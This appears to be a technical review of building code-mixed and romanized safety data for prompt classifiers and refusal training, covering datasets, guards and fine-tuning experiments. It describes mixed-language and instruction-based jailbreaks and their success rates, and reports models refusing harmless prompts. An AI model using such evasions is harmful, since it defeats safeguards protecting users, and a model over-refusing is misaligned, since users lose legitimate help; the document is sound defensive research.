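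The checks themselves can do more damage than the generator. Zhou and colleagues started with 3,355 prompts, made from 245 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones, and kept 2,693. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged whether each prompt preserved the original intent and how natural it was. The researchers removed 270 prompts that it rated as losing the intent, 128 for which it gave no verdict on intent, and 21 that it rated as impossible to interpret as a sentence. One more failed a check of its structure. They then removed another 243 because their experiment required all nine versions of a request to pass. (One prompt failed two checks, so the total removed is 662.)

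These losses fell mostly on two kinds of harm. The table counts harmful requests, each with several versions.

| Kind of request | Sampled | Both phrases marked | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| Chemical or biological | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 25 | 20 |
| Harassment or bullying | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| Other illegal acts | 48 | 42 | 40 |
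| General harm | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| AdvBench, a mixed collection | 69 | 60 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 245 | 190 |

The checks removed all 28 copyright requests and 14 of the 17 chemical or biological ones, but kept 187 of the 200 other requests. The total of 2,693 prompts doesn't show this imbalance. A model trained on this set would get many mixed-language examples about cybercrime but none about copyright, and might learn to refuse mixed-language prompts only for some kinds of harm.

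The copyright losses seem to come mostly from a faulty check. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 24 of the 28 original English copyright prompts as having lost their intent, although nobody had changed them. The chemical and biological requests failed because the checking model often returned an empty reply. The 14 that dropped out account for 105 of the 117 missing verdicts on harmful requests in the nine versions. The model seems to have been avoiding a dangerous subject, though Zhou and colleagues don't establish the cause.

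Developers can catch such errors by running the unchanged seeds through every check, since a seed that fails means the check is wrong. They should send prompts without a verdict to another model or a person, and compare the share of prompts lost for each type of harm before training. They also don't need to discard every version of a request when one fails. Keeping the versions that pass would leave about 2,940 prompts, probably including some about copyright, since 45 of the 252 copyright prompts passed the intent check.

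Naturalness filters need similar care. Five of the 21 prompts that the model rated impossible to interpret were unchanged English originals. A stricter filter, requiring a rating of at least 3 out of 5, would have kept 95% of the prompts in one single-language version but only 44% in one mixed version. It would therefore remove many of the mixed-language prompts the developer set out to make.

Some filtering probably helps. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sravani and Mamidi in which training on a smaller, filtered set of synthetic mixed text worked much better than training on the full set. But Kabir and colleagues cite earlier research in which even synthetic text that followed grammatical rules helped less than real mixed text, so filtering may not be enough to close the gap between synthetic and real text.

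In safety data, naturalness matters more for harmless prompts than for attacks. Attackers can write awkward sentences as long as the model understands them, so removing every awkward attack would make the training set less realistic. But if only the unsafe prompts are awkward, a classifier can learn to detect awkwardness instead of harm. The safest choice is to apply the same filter to harmless and unsafe prompts, then compare the naturalness ratings of those that remain.

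### Harmless counterparts in every form

Safe prompts need mixed-language versions too, or a classifier can learn to detect the mixture and ignore the request. If a training set has 2,000 mixed-language prompts, 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe, flagging all of them is right only half the time. Safe prompts also need versions in romanized text and any other form in the set.

The best counterparts differ from the harmful prompts in little besides the harm. JailbreakBench, one of TukaBench's sources, pairs a request for a guide to cheating in online exams with a request for a guide to getting an edge in them. A developer could mix the same two languages in both requests and translate the same parts, so that neither the topic nor the pattern of mixing reveals the label.

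The existing datasets only partly do this. Akinode and colleagues translated JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts into the African languages but made no mixed versions of them. Zhou and colleagues put harmless prompts from XSTest through the same process as the harmful ones, but only 50 of the original 100 remained in all nine versions.

Kabir and colleagues produced every safe prompt in all three forms, but these prompts are customer complaints, so they give a classifier little training on harmless questions about medicine, crime or politics.

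To test comprehension, Yoo and colleagues used their method to make 300 mixed-language questions on general knowledge. Models gave relevant answers to 78% to 88% of them. But the questions include German, Japanese, Portuguese and Hindi, which MultiJail lacks, and omit Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai and Javanese, which it contains. Combining the two sets for training would give the classifier another shortcut, because Thai words would appear only in unsafe prompts and Hindi words only in safe ones.

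### Keeping versions of a prompt together

Developers train on one part of a dataset and test on another. If the passport request is in the training set in Devanagari and in the test set in Latin letters, a classifier may label the test version correctly because it was trained on the same request. This is called leakage, and making several versions of each prompt greatly increases the risk. If every prompt has three versions and a random 70% of all versions go into the training set, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) that a version in the test set has at least one of the other two in the training set.

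The solution is to assign each seed to one part of the dataset before making new versions of it, and to keep all its versions there. Kabir and colleagues put 7,172 seeds in the training set, 1,024 in a validation set for choosing the best version of the classifier, and 2,049 in the test set, and kept the romanized and mixed versions with their seeds. They also kept parallel translations, formal and colloquial versions of the same request, and duplicate reviews together. A harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart should stay together too, because they share most of their words.

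Kabir and colleagues made 2,881 of their safe prompts by inserting product reviews into ten templates, one for each type of complaint. When splitting the data, they grouped identical reviews but not prompts made from the same template, so the training and test sets almost certainly still share template wording. A stricter split would reserve some templates for the test set.

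## Training prompt classifiers on mixed and romanized text

Kabir and colleagues trained the same classifier on each written form of the same Bangla prompts, which provides the most direct evidence on whether translated safety data is enough. Training on ordinary Bangla script worked fairly well against mixed prompts but hardly at all against romanized ones. Adding synthetic prompts in both forms closed most of the gap, but the test prompts were also synthetic, so it is less clear how the classifier would handle prompts from real users.

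### The same classifier trained on each form

The classifier, called BanglaShield like the dataset, grades each prompt on the dataset's four-level scale, from safe to severe. Kabir and colleagues built it by fine-tuning MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter encoder for Indian languages. They trained three versions, each on a different form of the same 7,172 requests. They trained a fourth, the full BanglaShield, on all three forms, for a total of 21,516 prompts. The table shows each version's macro-F1 on the 2,049 test requests.

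| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed | Tested on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed prompts only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized text only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The first row shows the results of training on single-language translation data, since most of the unsafe Bangla prompts were translated or adapted from English. That version scores 76.3 on mixed prompts. Training on the same number of mixed prompts instead raises the score by 9.6 points, to 85.9. On romanized prompts, switching to romanized training data raises the score by 40.8 points, from 39.4 to 80.2.

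Gemma 4, the best of the six general language models that Kabir and colleagues tested, scored 42.2 on mixed prompts and 41.6 on romanized ones without any training on this data. The classifier trained only on Bangla script scored 34 points higher than Gemma 4 on mixed prompts but two points lower on romanized ones. The classifier gave the right grade to 43.3% of the romanized prompts, compared with 34.1% for a program that labelled everything safe.

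Mixed training data doesn't make up for missing romanized data. It raises the romanized score by only 3.5 points over training on Bangla script, to 42.9. Replacing the original prompts also lowers the Bangla script score, by six points when the replacements are mixed and to 44.7 when they are romanized. A developer who wants to cover a new form should add it to the old data instead of replacing that data.

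This pattern fits the tokenization explanation well. MuRIL should have had some protection, since its developers trained it on transliterated pairs, which give the same text in two scripts. Even so, what it learned about classifying harm in one script apparently didn't transfer to the other, possibly because the fine-tuning examples in Bangla script didn't require it to use the connection between scripts.

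The version trained on romanized text scored 34.6 on mixed prompts, the lowest score in the table. About 60% of these prompts contain English words in Latin letters, so some of the text should have resembled the training data, but those words evidently didn't help much.

The dataset has no romanized Bangla mixed with English words. Results on such text would probably be closer to those in the romanized column than the mixed one, because nearly all of its Bangla words have unfamiliar spellings. If so, the 76.3 is a poor guide to how a classifier trained on translations would handle everyday code-switching.

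Classifiers that read bytes or characters instead of word fragments might need less romanized data. Dan and colleagues report that spelling variants and mixed scripts have led developers to try them. The newer version of Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, works this way. Such a classifier should cope better with different romanized spellings of a word, because they share most of their letters. But the Devanagari and Latin spellings of a word share no letters, so the classifier would still need examples to connect them.

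### Which part of the added data helped

The version trained on all three forms scores best in every column. It beats the version trained only on the matching form by 0.6 points on Bangla script, 2.4 on mixed prompts and 4.2 on romanized ones. The variety of forms may not explain these gains, because this version also had three times as many prompts. If Kabir and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data the same, it also had three times as many training steps. A fairer comparison would use 7,172 prompts in total, a third of them in each form.

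Kabir and colleagues trained each version only once. Their 95% intervals for the full version are about 1.5 points either way, but these account only for the choice of test prompts. Retraining from a different random start could also change the scores. The 0.6-point gain may well be noise and the 2.4-point gain is doubtful, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the 40.8-point gain.

They conclude that a stable classifier needs romanized training data and at least one of the other two forms. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't train a classifier on exactly two forms. The most useful one to add would be trained on Bangla script and romanized text, without mixed prompts. If it did as well on mixed prompts as the classifier trained on all three forms, developers could skip the word-swapping step, which produces the least natural text in the dataset. The classifier trained on all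 three forms leads the one trained on Bangla script alone by 12 points on mixed prompts, but part of that lead may come from the romanized examples or the extra training steps.

It also isn't clear how many attacks the single-form versions would let through. For those versions, Kabir and colleagues report only accuracy and macro-F1, which also count mistakes between unsafe grades. For the full version, the unsafe-as-safe rate is 0.7% in Bangla script, 1.0% on mixed prompts and 0.4% on romanized ones.

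The full version's macro-F1 is 3.5 points lower on romanized prompts than on those in Bangla script, yet it labels slightly fewer unsafe romanized prompts safe. Most of its extra mistakes are in grading severity. It gives too mild a grade to 12.1% of unsafe romanized prompts, compared with 8.9% of those in Bangla script. Most of these mistakes would not affect a filter that blocked everything above "safe", but a filter that blocked only harmful and severe prompts would let some of the misgraded prompts through.

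The drop to 39.4 is so large that it probably includes many unsafe prompts labelled safe, as happened with the general language models on romanized text. But it could also include many safe prompts labelled unsafe. The two errors would need different fixes, and the published scores don't distinguish between them.

### What the classifier may have learned about the dataset

A classifier can do well on this test partly by recognising where a prompt came from, because grades differ sharply between the six sources. For instance, all of the customer complaints are graded safe and none of the XSafety prompts are. For test prompts in Bangla script, the table compares the share that have their source's most common grade with the accuracy of the six language models and the full BanglaShield.

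| Source | Most common grade | Share with that grade | Average of six language models | BanglaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints | Safe | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LinguaSafe | Severe | 42.1% | 36.4% | 78.3% |
| XSafety | Harmful | 53.8% | 18.2% | 91.7% |
| BanglaSafe | Severe | 81.5% | 9.0% | 84.3% |
| IndicSafe | Safe | 34.0% | 51.8% | 93.0% |
| MultiJail | Severe | 54.0% | 24.1% | 79.4% |
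| All | | 63.4% | 48.5% | 88.9% |

A program that identified each prompt's source and always guessed that source's most common grade would be right 63.4% of the time, whereas the best of the six language models reached 52.4%. BanglaShield learned more than how to do this, because within LinguaSafe, XSafety and IndicSafe it is far more accurate than such a program would be.

The exception is BanglaSafe, where Kabir and colleagues present their result as evidence that their classifier, BanglaShield, handles culturally specific harms that language models miss. But BanglaShield scores 84.3%, and always answering "severe" would score 81.5%, a difference of three correct answers on 108 prompts. The language models' score of 9.0% also understates how well they would work for filtering, because a severe prompt labelled "harmful" counts as a mistake even though a filter would block it.

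The grades follow Kabir and colleagues' conversion rules. In XSafety, for example, attempts to make a model reveal its instructions became "harmful", while a category called "Unsafe Instruction Topic" became "offensive". BanglaShield was trained on thousands of examples graded by these rules, but the general language models received only the names of the four grades, from which they could not infer the rules. BanglaShield's lead of 42.8 to 46.1 points in macro-F1 over the best language model therefore partly reflects its familiarity with the labels.

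This problem affects the comparison between written forms less, because all four versions of the classifier had the same sources and rules. But a classifier might still recognise a customer complaint by the fixed wording of its template, which looks completely different in Latin letters. Some of the 40.8-point gain could therefore come from relearning such clues and not from recognising harm in a new script. Scores on LinguaSafe alone would be more convincing, since it contains all four grades. The full version's accuracy there falls from 78.3% in Bangla script to 72.8% in romanized text, but Kabir and colleagues don't break down the single-form versions' scores by source.

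A related problem is that one translation model spelled all the romanized prompts, for both training and testing, so BanglaShield was tested on the same kind of spellings it was trained on. The version trained on romanized text may therefore not do as well on messages that people typed themselves. The version trained only on Bangla script should still fail on them, because their spellings are at least as unlike its training data. A small test set of such messages would settle this with fairly little effort.

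### Harmless prompts

BanglaShield appears to block very few harmless prompts, but 576 of the 698 in the test are the easy customer complaints, which it always labels correctly. The other 122 come from LinguaSafe and IndicSafe, and IndicSafe's safe prompts include some chosen for being tricky or ambiguous.

Kabir and colleagues don't report how many of these 122 BanglaShield flags, but the number follows from two figures they do report. In Bangla script, the unsafe-as-safe rate of 0.7% means that the classifier labelled nine or ten of 1,351 unsafe prompts safe. Its F1 on the safe grade was 98.1%. F1 can also be written as:

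F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + unsafe prompts labelled safe + safe prompts flagged)

where "correct" is the number of safe prompts labelled safe. With ten unsafe prompts labelled safe and 16 safe ones flagged, this gives 2 × 682 / (1,364 + 10 + 16) = 0.981. Allowing for rounding, the classifier flagged between 16 and 18 safe prompts. None of them were customer complaints, so all came from the other 122, which makes the rate about 14%. The same calculation for romanized text gives 23 or 24 prompts, or about 19%.

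Over all 698 safe prompts, these rates would be only about 2.4% and 3.4%. The higher rates better indicate how BanglaShield would treat a legitimate question on a sensitive subject, although with 122 prompts the true figures could easily be six or seven points higher or lower. The higher rates also overstate how many safe prompts a chatbot would block if it blocked only the top two grades, because it would still answer those labelled "offensive".

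Training on romanized text reduced missed attacks to a very low level, but the classifier still flags close to one in five of the harder safe prompts. Kabir and colleagues don't give the figures needed to calculate this rate for the single-form versions, so it is unknown whether adding the mixed and romanized forms raised or lowered it.

### Other classifiers

Romanized examples still seem necessary even with a much larger set of translated data. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to extend an existing safety dataset to ten Indian languages, with about 25,000 training entries in each. The Bangla part alone has more entries than all three forms of BanglaShield's training set together. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on this data, a model with about 17 times as many parameters as MuRIL. But when Kabir and colleagues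 tested the resulting guard, it missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla as in Bangla script.

Comparing IndicGuard with BanglaShield is not entirely fair, because IndicGuard uses its own definition of "unsafe" and was not trained on the sources used in the test. But both disadvantages apply equally to Bangla script, so they are unlikely to explain the doubling with romanization.

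Bramhecha and colleagues compared training sets that differed in content, not in written form. They started with generic harms, then added prompts about Indian social and cultural issues, and finally jailbreaks. They also compared one model for all the languages with a separate model for each. They mention mixed-language conversations as a particular challenge in India, but every prompt in their data is in a single language.

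They also report that IndicGuard works on six Indian languages that it never trained on, including Dogri, Konkani and Sanskrit. It may do better on these than on romanized Bangla, even though it trained on Bangla, because it knows their script. People usually write these three languages in Devanagari, which is also the script of Hindi and Marathi, both in the training data. The Bangla table is consistent with this explanation, since inserting foreign words did much less damage than changing the alphabet.

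IndicGuard's over-refusal results depend heavily on the test. Bramhecha and colleagues found that it refused none of the safe but sensitive prompts in XSTest. Kabir and colleagues found that it flagged 10.6% of the safe prompts in Bangla script, or about 74 of 698, though their technical setup was slightly different, which could account for some of the difference. Even a perfect over-refusal score on one test may be unreliable for languages and topics that the test didn't cover.

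RotaVision, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, offers some evidence that romanized training data helps in Hindi. Its *sakshi-guard-mix* classifies Hindi, English and Hinglish text as safe or toxic. The training data starts with 29,500 examples from a hate-speech dataset. The company then added romanized versions of the Devanagari examples, which it says "measurably helps" with mixed text. It romanized only the training data, so the classifier's test score does not depend on recognising the output of the same conversion program.

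This is weak evidence, because RotaVision's description of that step gives no figure for the improvement, and toxic comments differ from requests for harmful help. RotaVision's use of the classifier is more instructive, since flagged messages go to a person for review and the classifier never blocks anything by itself. A false alarm on harmless Hinglish therefore does less harm to the user, but this approach requires paying reviewers.

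BanglaVeilGuard, from 2026, comes closer to BanglaShield's purpose. Kabir and colleagues describe it as a prompt guard with three classes, tested on six forms of Bangla, including romanized and mixed text. It separates unsafe prompts from those that are safe but sensitive, a distinction a classifier can't learn from BanglaShield's customer complaints. However, BanglaVeilGuard's test does not use the same requests in every form, so a lower score on one form could mean only that the prompts in that form were harder. Its developers also did not release the guard, so other researchers can't run it on BanglaShield's test set.

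### Translating into English before classifying

Developers can also use a translation model to turn mixed or romanized prompts into English, then judge them with an unmodified English classifier. Dan and colleagues note that this can compete with multilingual classifiers because English ones are more mature. Developers also don't need to make classifier training examples in every possible mixture, but the translation model has to understand those mixtures. Dan and colleagues warn that translation errors carry through to the classifier, particularly with dialects and mixed text.

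Suppose a user asks, "Insurance ka dava kaise karun?" (How do I make an insurance claim?). In Devanagari, the word for "claim" is दावा and the word for "medicine" is दवा, but people may write both as "dava" in Latin letters. If the translation model uses the wrong meaning, the classifier receives a strange question about medicine, with no indication that the user wrote something else.

The same kind of error can be more serious with a harmful prompt. The translation may drop or soften the harmful part, and the classifier will then approve the prompt. The main model still receives the original and may understand it. If the translation keeps the harmful meaning of 90% of prompts and the classifier catches 95% of those, together they catch about 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Improving the classifier alone could never bring the rate much above 90%. Dan and colleagues point out that translation systems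 can also add toxic wording that was not in the original, which would lead the classifier to block harmless users.

X-Guard, a 2025 system that Kabir and colleagues list among the guards for code-switched text, combines two fine-tuned models. One translates prompts into English, and the other, with 3 billion parameters, judges them. On 100 mixed-language prompts, X-Guard scored 83%, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. With so few prompts, the 21-point gap is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

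Translation may not be the cause of the gap, since the two systems also differ in their training data and base models. A cleaner experiment would run one classifier on the original prompts and again on their translations. X-Guard scored 97.2% in English but averaged 70.4% over 132 languages. If its classifier is as good on a correct translation as on an English prompt, translation errors must account for most of the 27-point difference. The average includes many languages with very little text to train a translation model on, so the drop for Hindi or Bangla is probably smaller.

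Banerjee and colleagues also propose translation as a remedy, concluding in the first version of their paper that selectively translating high-risk words can preserve safe behaviour. But the word-replacement experiment behind this conclusion translated toxic words out of English, so it didn't repair any mixed prompts. A safeguard would instead have to find the dangerous words in a mixed prompt and translate them into English.

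The abstract of a later version reports a translation-based method that recovers roughly 80% of the safety lost to mixing. For phi-4B, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 9% in English to 68% when prompts were mixed, that recovery would bring the rate down to about 21%, still more than twice the English rate. The original comparison was between mixed and English prompts, so translation would undo the effect of using another language as well as the effect of mixing. The 80% figure also does not cover harmless prompts, which a poor translation could make look dangerous.

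A developer could combine the two methods by classifying both the original prompt and its translation, and blocking the prompt if either is flagged as unsafe. Suppose each check misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would miss only 4% of attacks but flag almost 10% of harmless prompts. But the mistakes would overlap, because an odd spelling that causes a classifier error may also cause a translation error, so the gain would be smaller. A third option is to convert romanized text back to its native script before classifying it. The version of BanglaShield trained only on Bangla script scores 87.2 on that script, so an accurate conversion might recover much of the 48 points it loses on romanized text. Kabir and colleagues did not try this, and ambiguous words such as "dava" would cause problems here too.

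## Training the model itself to refuse mixed-language requests

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding mixed-language examples to refusal training makes a model safer than training on translations alone does. Gupta and colleagues recommend adding such examples but report no test. In the closest work, researchers trained models on translated refusals and then attacked them with mixed-language prompts. With standard training methods, one model usually became much safer and another did not improve.

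BanglaShield improved with mixed and romanized data, but this doesn't show that the same data would make a chatbot refuse more harmful mixed-language requests. BanglaShield began as a small encoder that had never graded prompts for harm, while a chatbot has usually had some safety training and may already connect a mixed request with its English version. Even if the chatbot gets better at recognizing harm, it may not refuse more often.

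### Refusals and preference pairs

In supervised fine-tuning, each prompt comes with one answer for the model to copy. If a developer didn't want its model to help with passports, a mixed-language example would pair "Main apna passport kaise renew karun?" with "Sorry, I can't help with passports." Training makes each word of that refusal more likely after that prompt.

A preference pair adds a second, worse answer, such as instructions for filling in the form. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, trains the model to favour the better answer:

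loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the safe answer − gain of the unsafe answer))

An answer's gain is the change in its log probability since training began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point.

Developers can have the model write the refusals itself. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with ones the model produced when a system prompt induced it to refuse, and adopted the model's. The model may not refuse a mixed-language prompt, so a developer can give it the English version and pair the resulting refusal with the mixed-language prompt.

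### The early example

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on their 500 Self-Defence pairs, each in a single language. The average rate of unsafe answers to MultiJail prompts in the nine non-English languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%.

They also tested a crude form of mixing by combining an English instruction designed to defeat safeguards with a harmful request in another language. This combination succeeded 80.9% of the time before training and 60.0% after. The translated data therefore helped proportionally less, but mixing may not be the reason. The same instruction had raised the unsafe rate for English prompts from 0.6% to 72.1%, so most of the difficulty came from the instruction.

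Deng and colleagues varied the share of unsafe pairs in the training data, using 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. As the share rose, the model became safer but did worse on 180 questions testing inference and common sense in several languages. They suspect that overly brief refusals caused the drop, and suggest longer ones that explain why a request is unsafe. The 180 questions measure general ability, so they don't show how often the model declined harmless requests.

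### Translated training data against mixed attacks

The most relevant experiment is by Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*. They paired each model's own refusals of 100 harmful English prompts with unsafe answers from an existing dataset, then translated everything into six other languages with Google Translate. This gave 700 preference pairs, none of which mixed languages. After training the models on these pairs, they tested them on MultiJail in six languages, including English, and on Yoo and colleagues' ten-language mixtures.

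The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for five of the eleven conditions. ORPO is another preference method, and MPO is the one Zhao and colleagues propose.

| Training | Llama 3.1 (8B), MultiJail | Llama 3.1 (8B), mixed | Gemma 2 (9B), MultiJail | Gemma 2 (9B), mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 31.9 | 18.1 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
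| DPO | 14.7 | 5.7 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Training Llama on translated data substantially protected it against mixed-language prompts. Before training, mixed prompts succeeded slightly more often than English ones (18.1% against 14.6%). After DPO, they succeeded slightly less often (5.7% against 6.3%), so the gap on these prompts had closed without any mixed-language training examples.

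This is more surprising because DPO barely changed the rate for Swahili, which went from 37.8% to 37.1%. The model may have relied on the parts of each mixture that it handled best. If so, DPO should also help with everyday mixtures that include English, but it might not help with a mixture of two rare languages.

The results are less encouraging for Gemma, since none of the nine standard methods lowered its attack success rate on mixed prompts and most raised it by one or two percentage points. The increase from 4.8% to 5.7% under DPO is only three more successful attacks out of 315 prompts, which could easily be noise. Still, the rates under all nine methods make a large benefit unlikely.

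Both results are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks. Some of Llama's improvement could come from fewer irrelevant replies rather than fewer harmful ones. They also did not train a model on the English pairs alone, so those pairs might have produced much of the gain. The training data included six of the ten languages in the mixtures, and the experiment did not cover romanized text.

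MPO did better than the standard methods on both models. It starts from the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers the safe answer:

reward gap = log probability of safe answer / its length − log probability of unsafe answer / its length

In Llama, the average gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali. For each translated pair, MPO pushes the gap towards the original model's gap for the same pair in English:

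loss = (β × gap in the other language − original gap in English)² + penalty for changing how the model represents English prompts

A developer could treat the mixed version of a request as another language and give it the same English target. This would link the versions directly, much as training on matching triples did for Mazumder and colleagues' encoders. Zhao and colleagues also found that MPO kept its lead with weaker translation models, while the other methods' results varied considerably. MPO's tolerance of poor translations could be useful for word-swapped prompts, which contain many errors, but the researchers didn't test it on mixed data.

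More recent projects still train on whole-prompt translations. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes all its training prompts from XSafety, which has 2,800 requests in each of ten languages. *LASA* (2026) trains on English, Chinese and Korean, and tests on ten languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), the largest project of this kind, expanded 2,000 harmful English prompts into 44 languages for training. Attack success fell almost as much in languages outside the training set as in those inside it. This is some evidence that protection can extend to new languages, and if it can, it may well extend to a mixture of two familiar ones. Romanized text is probably a harder case.

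### Harmless requests in mixed language

The best evidence that refusal training also needs harmless examples comes from Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish is a distinct language variety rather than code-switching, but it poses a similar problem for a model trained mostly on standard English.

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) built prompts from real posts on Singaporean forums and fine-tuned SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages. They trained each version on 25,000 samples and tested it on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 harmless prompts. KTO, one of the fine-tuning methods, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use harmless prompts that have only one answer.

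| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised, unsafe and harmless prompts | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO, unsafe prompts only | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO on unsafe prompts only | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Supervised, then KTO on both | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison because they use the same method. Adding harmless prompts to the KTO stage cut false refusals from 30.6% to 1.0% and left refusals of unsafe prompts almost unchanged. A developer who added only harmful mixed-language prompts could end up with a model that refuses many ordinary requests from bilingual users. Lim and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless prompts in standard English, so it isn't clear whether the models learned to refuse Singlish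 or to refuse more of everything.

The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the best model's rate of toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% matches the share of unsafe prompts that the model now refuses, among those it did not refuse before. Nearly all the remaining "toxic" answers must also have counted as refusals, so the automatic toxicity detector may have reacted to insults that the refusals repeated.

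DPO doesn't have to cause over-refusal, because for harmless prompts the developer can reverse the pair and rank a useful answer above a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. On Llama 3.1, attack success on their multilingual version of the HarmBench test fell from 15.9% to 1.7% after fine-tuning and was 2.0% after DPO. Refusals of the matched harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 14.1% after fine-tuning, then fell to 5.3% after DPO. On Olmo 3, a smaller open model, these refusals rose from 2.7% to 28.4% and fell only to 19.8%.

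These over-refusal rates may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The loss of ability is harder to dismiss. Llama's score on a school mathematics test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, though Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data they mixed in may have caused part of the drop.

Training only on harmless mixed-language text is also risky. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or synthetic languages weakened a model's safety even though the data were benign. A developer who teaches a model Hinglish to make it more useful should therefore retest its refusals.

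### The language of the refusal and the share of mixed data

The model can refuse the passport request in English, in Devanagari, or in a mixture such as "Sorry, main passport mein help nahi kar sakta." Researchers don't seem to have compared these options. English refusals are easy to produce and check, but if useful answers in the same data are in Hinglish, the model might learn to associate refusing with English and then refuse less often when a user asks for a Hinglish answer. Using the same language rule for refusals and useful answers, such as replying in the language and script of the request, would avoid this.

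Script also affects preference training because the same answer can take many more tokens in one script than in another. Zhao and colleagues divide by length when computing the reward gap, partly because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. When they removed this step, Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail rose from 6.0% to 45.1%, higher than before training. Answer lengths would vary even more in a dataset that combines Devanagari and Latin scripts.

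The best share of mixed examples is unknown. Deng and colleagues' results give reason to watch the total share of harmful prompts, and Zhao and colleagues found that too much data made some standard methods worse. A sensible starting point is to keep the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts the same in every form. With Deng and colleagues' ratio of three to seven, 1,000 mixed examples would include 300 refusals and 700 ordinary answers.

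Refusal training needs examples that mix languages in the instruction as well as the content. In a harmful request, the instruction is part of what the model has to recognise, and bilingual users mix languages there too. Gupta and colleagues give the common advice to keep the instruction in a language such as English and mix only the content, but their advice is for teaching general tasks.

### An experiment that would answer the question

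A direct test would be to fine-tune one model on four training sets of equal size, built from the same seed requests. Suppose there are 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless counterparts, each with 12 English wordings. Every set would contain the same 12,000 wordings, and the sets would differ only in the form of those wordings. The table shows how many of each request's 12 wordings would appear in each form.

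| Training set | English | Hindi in Devanagari | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translations | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Translations plus mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Translations plus mixed plus romanized | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mixed prompts would keep Hindi words in Devanagari, to separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of script. The romanized prompts would include both plain Hindi and Hinglish. All the answers could be in English at first, so that only the prompts differ. In a second round, each answer could match the language of its request.

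The experiment needs a model that refuses most harmful requests in English but often fails to refuse mixed-language ones. Gemma 2 would be a poor choice because its failure rate of 4.8% leaves little room for improvement. Each training set needs several runs from different random starts, all with the same number of steps. The test would use new harmful and harmless requests in every form.

| Result | What it would support |
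|---|---|
| All four sets give similarly low rates of unsafe answers to mixed prompts | English safety data is enough |
| Translations do better than English only, and mixed examples add nothing | Single-language translation data is enough |
| Mixed examples reduce unsafe answers, and refusals of harmless mixed prompts stay level | Synthetic mixed data helps close the gap |
| Mixed examples reduce unsafe answers, but refusals of harmless mixed prompts rise | The model has partly learned to refuse mixing itself |
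| Only the fourth set does better on romanized prompts | Romanized text needs its own examples |
| Confused answers remain common with every set | The model needs more general text in the language first |

Because the sets are the same size, each new form displaces some English and Hindi examples. If a model trained on the fourth set did worse in English, training on a larger version with the original examples restored would show whether losing those examples was the cause. A fifth set with translations and romanized text but no mixed prompts would show whether the mixed examples are needed.

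The test has to be large enough to detect a small effect. In the 2024 experiment, mixing added about four points over a single low-resource language. If mixed training data reduced unsafe answers from 10% to 6%, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3.4 points with 500 harmful prompts and 2.4 points with 1,000, not counting variation between training runs.

A smaller first step would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' experiment but replace some of the 600 translated pairs with mixed-language versions of the same requests. This would need only 700 pairs per model. The test should include everyday language mixtures and harmless requests as well as ten-language attacks.

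## Testing whether the added data worked

If a developer generates mixed-language test prompts the same way as the training prompts, the trained model will probably do well on them, but that would show only that it can handle one generator's output. A better test includes prompts from generators the model didn't train on, new language pairs and spellings, and text that bilingual people wrote themselves.

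### A test set that can show failure

The test requests should be new, for the same reason that developers keep all versions of a request together when they split their data. Some of the ways the test prompts mix languages should also be new.

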